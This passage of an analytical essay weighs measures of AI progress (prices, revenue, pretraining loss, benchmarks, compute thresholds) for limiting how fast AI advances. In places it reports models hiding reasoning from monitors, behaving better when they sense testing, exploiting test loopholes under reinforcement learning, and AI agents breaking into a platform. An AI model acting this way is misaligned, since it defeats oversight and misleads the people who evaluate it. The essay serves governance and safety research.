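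In Zhu's data, with estimates treated as exact, removing the six benchmarks roughly halved the calculated price of a unit of capability, while the rise in average capability stayed almost the same. So a ranking may be good enough for choosing a model but not for calculating how much more capability a dollar buys. Dividing price by benchmark points, or valuing a company by its lead in points, has the same problem.

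Zhu can't show that the six benchmarks were contaminated, since models from different years differ in other ways. The prices are list prices, without discounts, and the index weights little-used and popular models equally. Quality-adjusted prices fell faster than matched-model prices in all six central estimates, but two of the six intervals include zero decline.

#### Tokens and finished tasks

Zhu's 40% annual price decline is far smaller than Roodman's 13-fold decline. Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a particular score, while Zhu covers the whole market. Zhu's index also measures the price per token, so it leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens. For the cheapest listings among the more capable models, Zhu finds that log price falls by 0.46 to 0.84 a year, compared with 2.56 for a 13-fold decline.

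Neither figure measures the cost of finished work. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task on a fixed set of tests, but could not establish whether it had risen or fallen. The only available token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Mira, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objects that real work also needs retries and a person to approve the result, and so expects its cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

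### What OpenAI's flat revenue can show

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn of 2026 while its models kept improving. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations (relayed in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The models' pretraining loss and benchmark scores did not stop improving so abruptly.

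The plateau shows that a better model need not bring in more money within weeks, but not that customers have stopped paying for capability. GPT-6.2 came out in November, so it was on sale for less than half of the two months. Customers may also care more about a model's lead over its rivals than about how capable it is, and no company gains a lead if every company's models improve by the same amount. One early tester quoted by Forlini preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, and new models from Google and Amazon were well received.

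Total revenue also depends on both price and use. If prices fall by 40%, use must rise by 67% to keep revenue the same. Revenue could therefore stay flat while the amount of work that models do grows rapidly, though Landymore reports that insiders blame customers for not spending more. Some of OpenAI's income comes from advertising, which probably depends more on the number of users than on how well the model reasons.

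Annualized revenue is an imprecise measure. Landymore describes OpenAI's version as income from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent use, but OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. Even a longer series would not show whether OpenAI's scores and revenue are causally linked, because both have risen over the years and two rising series correlate even if neither causes the other.

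Profit is even less closely connected to scores. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. At that rate, it would lose $54 billion in a year, more than its annualized revenue. Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors have covered such losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in AI prices. A company that sells tokens for less than they cost to produce will lose more money if its model becomes more popular.

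### What an investor should ask for

An investor should ask for the cost per accepted task on customers' own work, measured every month and including failed attempts and the time people spend checking and correcting results. The investor should also see the distribution of errors as well as the average, since one expensive failure can outweigh many small savings. The cost per accepted task can then be compared with the cost of using the cheapest rival that does the same work acceptably, because that rival limits what the company can charge. A rival's benchmark scores are useful as an early sign that such a competitor is coming.

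Revenue figures are more useful when they separate price from volume and new customers from old ones. Suppose two companies each report 20% revenue growth, one by selling 20% more at the same prices and the other by cutting prices 40% and selling twice as much. If the cost of computing per task has not changed, the second company's computing bill has doubled while its revenue has risen only 20%. To tell whether that growth is profitable, an investor needs to know how much the company spends on computing for each task it sells.

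## Which measure suits which decision?

A developer forecasting its next model can rely mainly on pretraining loss, while buyers and investors learn more from results on real work. No single measure is a good enough basis for limiting how fast AI advances, partly because the companies that supply the figures would benefit from looking weaker than they are.

| Decision | Most informative measure | Main failure | Second measure to check it |
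|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the next model in a family | Pretraining loss, predicted from small models trained on the same data | New training data or post-training changes how loss relates to scores | Scores of the family's latest finished models |
| Choosing a product | Cost per accepted task in a trial on the buyer's own work | A short trial may include no serious errors | A recent benchmark that resembles the work |
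| Valuing a company | Cost per accepted task, compared with the cheapest acceptable rival | The company chooses which customers and tasks to report | Revenue, split into price and volume |
| Limiting how fast AI advances | Capabilities of finished models, including unreleased ones | Results come only after training, and hard tests run out | Pretraining loss on a shared text |

A developer could also forecast accuracy directly from training compute, as Krajewski and colleagues did. But their formula is for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, so a developer that trains a small model on far more text would have to refit it.

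A buyer's small trial can miss serious errors if they are rare. If one job in 100 goes badly wrong, a trial of 50 jobs has a 60% chance of including no such failures. A benchmark with hundreds of similar tasks is more likely to reveal the problem.

### Pachocki's case for a limit on loss

Pachocki argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Under the central proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone might be a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once they had reached the milestone, developers would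 agree on the next limit.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.70 to 0.68 on OpenAI's scale, but does not name a first limit. Nobody knows what these capabilities will be, and current tests may not measure them. Pachocki also expects models in this range to be harder to audit and more aware that they are being tested.

OpenAI may reach this range soon. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, and the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 is about halfway between that and 0.70. At the 2026 rate that METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate, OpenAI's released models would enter the range in about five months and leave it about a month and a half later. At the average rate since GPT-4, they would take a year and a half to enter it.

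Pachocki gives several reasons for choosing loss, according to 机器之心. Loss summarises a wide range of abilities in a single number and does not saturate as easily as a benchmark. It can also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own, so a limit based on loss could stop a model before anyone trains it to act as an agent.

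### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it is far removed from tests that people can act on, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Loss is hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's own code, far below 0.68. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token, so a limit that doesn't correct for this would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the correction was not hard.

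Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could easily build a shared test set. Converting loss to bits per byte would make models with different tokenizers comparable. The choice of text would be harder to agree on, because models trained on different data can rank differently on different texts, and every company would want a text that made its own models look weak.

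Mowshowitz argues in Don't Worry About the Vase that figures from different companies need not be comparable at first, because the change in loss within one family of models matters most. An agreement could therefore have each company limit how far its own loss falls. But equal percentage limits would not be equally strict, since the removable part of the loss is unknown and may differ between the companies' test texts.

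The unknown floor also makes it hard to judge how big a step any limit allows. Going from 0.761 to 0.70 would eliminate 38% of the remaining reducible loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30.

A regulator also can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can break into a computer network. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who says nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about this or about the floor, because both problems concern when to impose a limit. They think progress should slow down now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. Anyone who disagrees would still need evidence linking a particular loss to a particular danger.

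### Could a loss limit make AI less safe?

Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning (RL), developers could easily distort it, and they might respond to the limit by relying more on RL.

A limit of 0.89 at the start of 2025, for instance, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which had a slightly higher loss but much higher benchmark scores. Larsen and colleagues think this gap could matter even more in future. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. That AI could then probably build still more capable ones without breaking the limit.

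The objection about heavier RL goes further, because it implies that a loss limit could do harm. Kaplan expects that developers who could not improve their base models would train smaller, cheaper ones with much more RL. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, where the limit would not apply.

Kaplan's evidence that this would be less safe comes from four Claude models that went through post-training in the same batch. Anthropic scored their misaligned behaviour with an automated audit, in which lower scores are better. According to 机器之心, Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it would in use.

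The comparison shows that models with stronger base models did better after similar post-training, but it doesn't show that more RL on the same base model makes behaviour worse. For that half of the argument, Kaplan relies on Anthropic's experience with its RL environments. If the tests in a programming environment have a loophole that lets wrong code pass, RL will reward the model for using it, and more training will strengthen the habit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's statement that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. This is a good reason to inspect RL environments, whether or not anyone limits pretraining.

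OpenAI mainly worries that stronger base models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that there is evidence for this. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the monitors can also use stronger base models, and concludes that limiting pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted is the greater risk.

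There is too little published evidence to decide between these views. A better test would be to train two models to the same capability, one with stronger pretraining and the other with more RL, then compare how they behave and how often monitors catch them when they misbehave.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. People look for the easiest way to change the number, which may not change what the number was supposed to measure. The law applies to loss, benchmarks and training compute, but the easiest way to change each one is different.

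Kaplan argues that changes to the training method or the format of the test data can raise the loss without making the finished model less capable. If two training methods lead to equally good products, a company close to the limit will choose the one with the higher loss, even if it isn't trying to cheat. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this choice costs the company almost nothing.

Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to distort than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training methods and data. The auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They could still face hard cases, such as when a developer has a good technical reason to train for something other than predicting the next token.

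Companies currently have reason to inflate their benchmark scores, by training for the test or publishing the best of many results. A limit on scores would instead give them reason to score low. Kaplan argues that a company can lower its capability scores only by making its product worse or by lying, and that an audit is more likely to catch a lie. This is convincing for models on sale, but a company could test an unreleased model with little reasoning time and few tools, and no customer could find out that it can do better.

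Limits based on individual benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so scores cannot legitimately go much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. If regulators had set a first limit at 90%, they would have had only about three points left for later limits. An index such as the ECI avoids this problem, but its margins of error are wide enough that two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model had exceeded the limit.

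A limit on training compute gives developers a reason to get more out of each operation. As their methods improve, the limit gets weaker even if every company obeys it. Companies would look for more efficient methods anyway because they save money.

### Training compute and the 10²⁶ threshold

Compute and capability can diverge widely, as Anthropic's Claude models show. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, announced on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

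According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to define the frontier models that trigger safety duties. A model trained with less falls outside the definition, however capable it is. McCandlish says relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by AI agents at a platform for sharing models, outside regulation.

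The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models but not some models just below them.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for large developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs. A lower threshold would also cover older and weaker models, such as the largest Llama 3 model from 2024, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train by the formula C = 6ND. Restricting the rule to large developers would at least exempt small companies that train models of that size.

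Lowering the threshold once would not keep it up to date. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 were worth about as much as tripling compute. If methods improved that much every year, after two years a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would originally have needed 9 × 10²⁵. Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limits on its research could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

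The same trend weakens international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres. One proposal, called Plan A, would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every centre large enough to use them. backslashN worries that unmonitored centres may soon be large enough to train dangerous models. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, at 40% of their top speed. A run of 10²⁵ would need only about 3,200, which would be much easier to hide. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established.

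Compute still has advantages over loss and benchmark scores. A developer can estimate how much compute a run will use before starting it, and inspectors can count chips without seeing the model. Developers also still need compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Compute thresholds are therefore more useful for deciding which companies must report to a regulator than for judging how capable their models are.

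### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measure that developers can take only after training: a general capability index such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved. Each would cover something the others leave out. For example, heavier RL would raise the capability index even if loss stayed the same, while a fall in loss would be an early sign of gains that post-training had not yet brought out.

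Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three further figures: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Lorica also thinks progress in monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

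The evaluators would work inside the companies, and according to 机器之心, both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to its internal risk teams', so they can test models before release. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 6.9 points higher on the AECI than Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale. A limit that counted only released models would have missed that difference.

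Testing takes time, and a new model can start speeding up research as soon as its training ends. Kaplan therefore links these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a number of days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

The tests may not be good enough for this role. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in a call for research proposals that commitments tied to AI capabilities depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to be accurate enough. Kinniment and colleagues had difficulty measuring skills relevant to AI research, which suggests that this is still a problem.

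Outside evaluators may also be unable to show the public or other companies what they have found. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an early example. News outlets such as AP (2026) could report the main result, but Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, but much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders could not judge between them. Rivals that must all obey a limit might trust a single published loss figure more easily than a conclusion based on secret evidence.

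### Limits on models and limits on research

Even a perfect measure would not prevent what Larsen and colleagues call overhang. A limit on new models does not stop a company from finding better ways to train them, so unused improvements accumulate. Suppose a limit holds OpenAI at a loss of 0.70 for a year while its methods keep improving at the 2026 rate. When the limit ends, its next model could have a loss of about 0.54, a larger drop than from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Its methods would probably improve more slowly than that, because researchers learn from training large models. But a rival could steal the improvements, or a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly.

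Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, considers this a reason to limit AI research itself, not only the resulting models. Stein-Perlman would prefer caps on compute, followed by delays before companies can use new models. Larsen and colleagues respond that almost every way of slowing AI down creates an overhang. For example, if companies move computing power away from capabilities research, they can later move it back. Larsen and colleagues think an overhang does more harm than good only if faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained.

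Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They consider it weaker than other proposals but still worth adopting if a reasonable third party enforces it, though Pachocki does not say who would. They hope companies would start with an imperfect standard and improve it, and think the benefit of having one probably outweighs the risk that it would displace better measures.

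Larsen et al. and Kaplan agree that loss should be one measure among several, but they disagree about whether a loss limit would be useful by itself. That depends on how far companies could make up for the limit with RL, and how dangerous doing so would be. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that companies could make up for a lot, so I think a loss limit should take effect at the same time as outside checks on RL and on finished models.

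Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. That would reduce the overhang, but inspectors would find compliance harder to check than a loss figure, because they would have to decide which experiments count as pretraining research.
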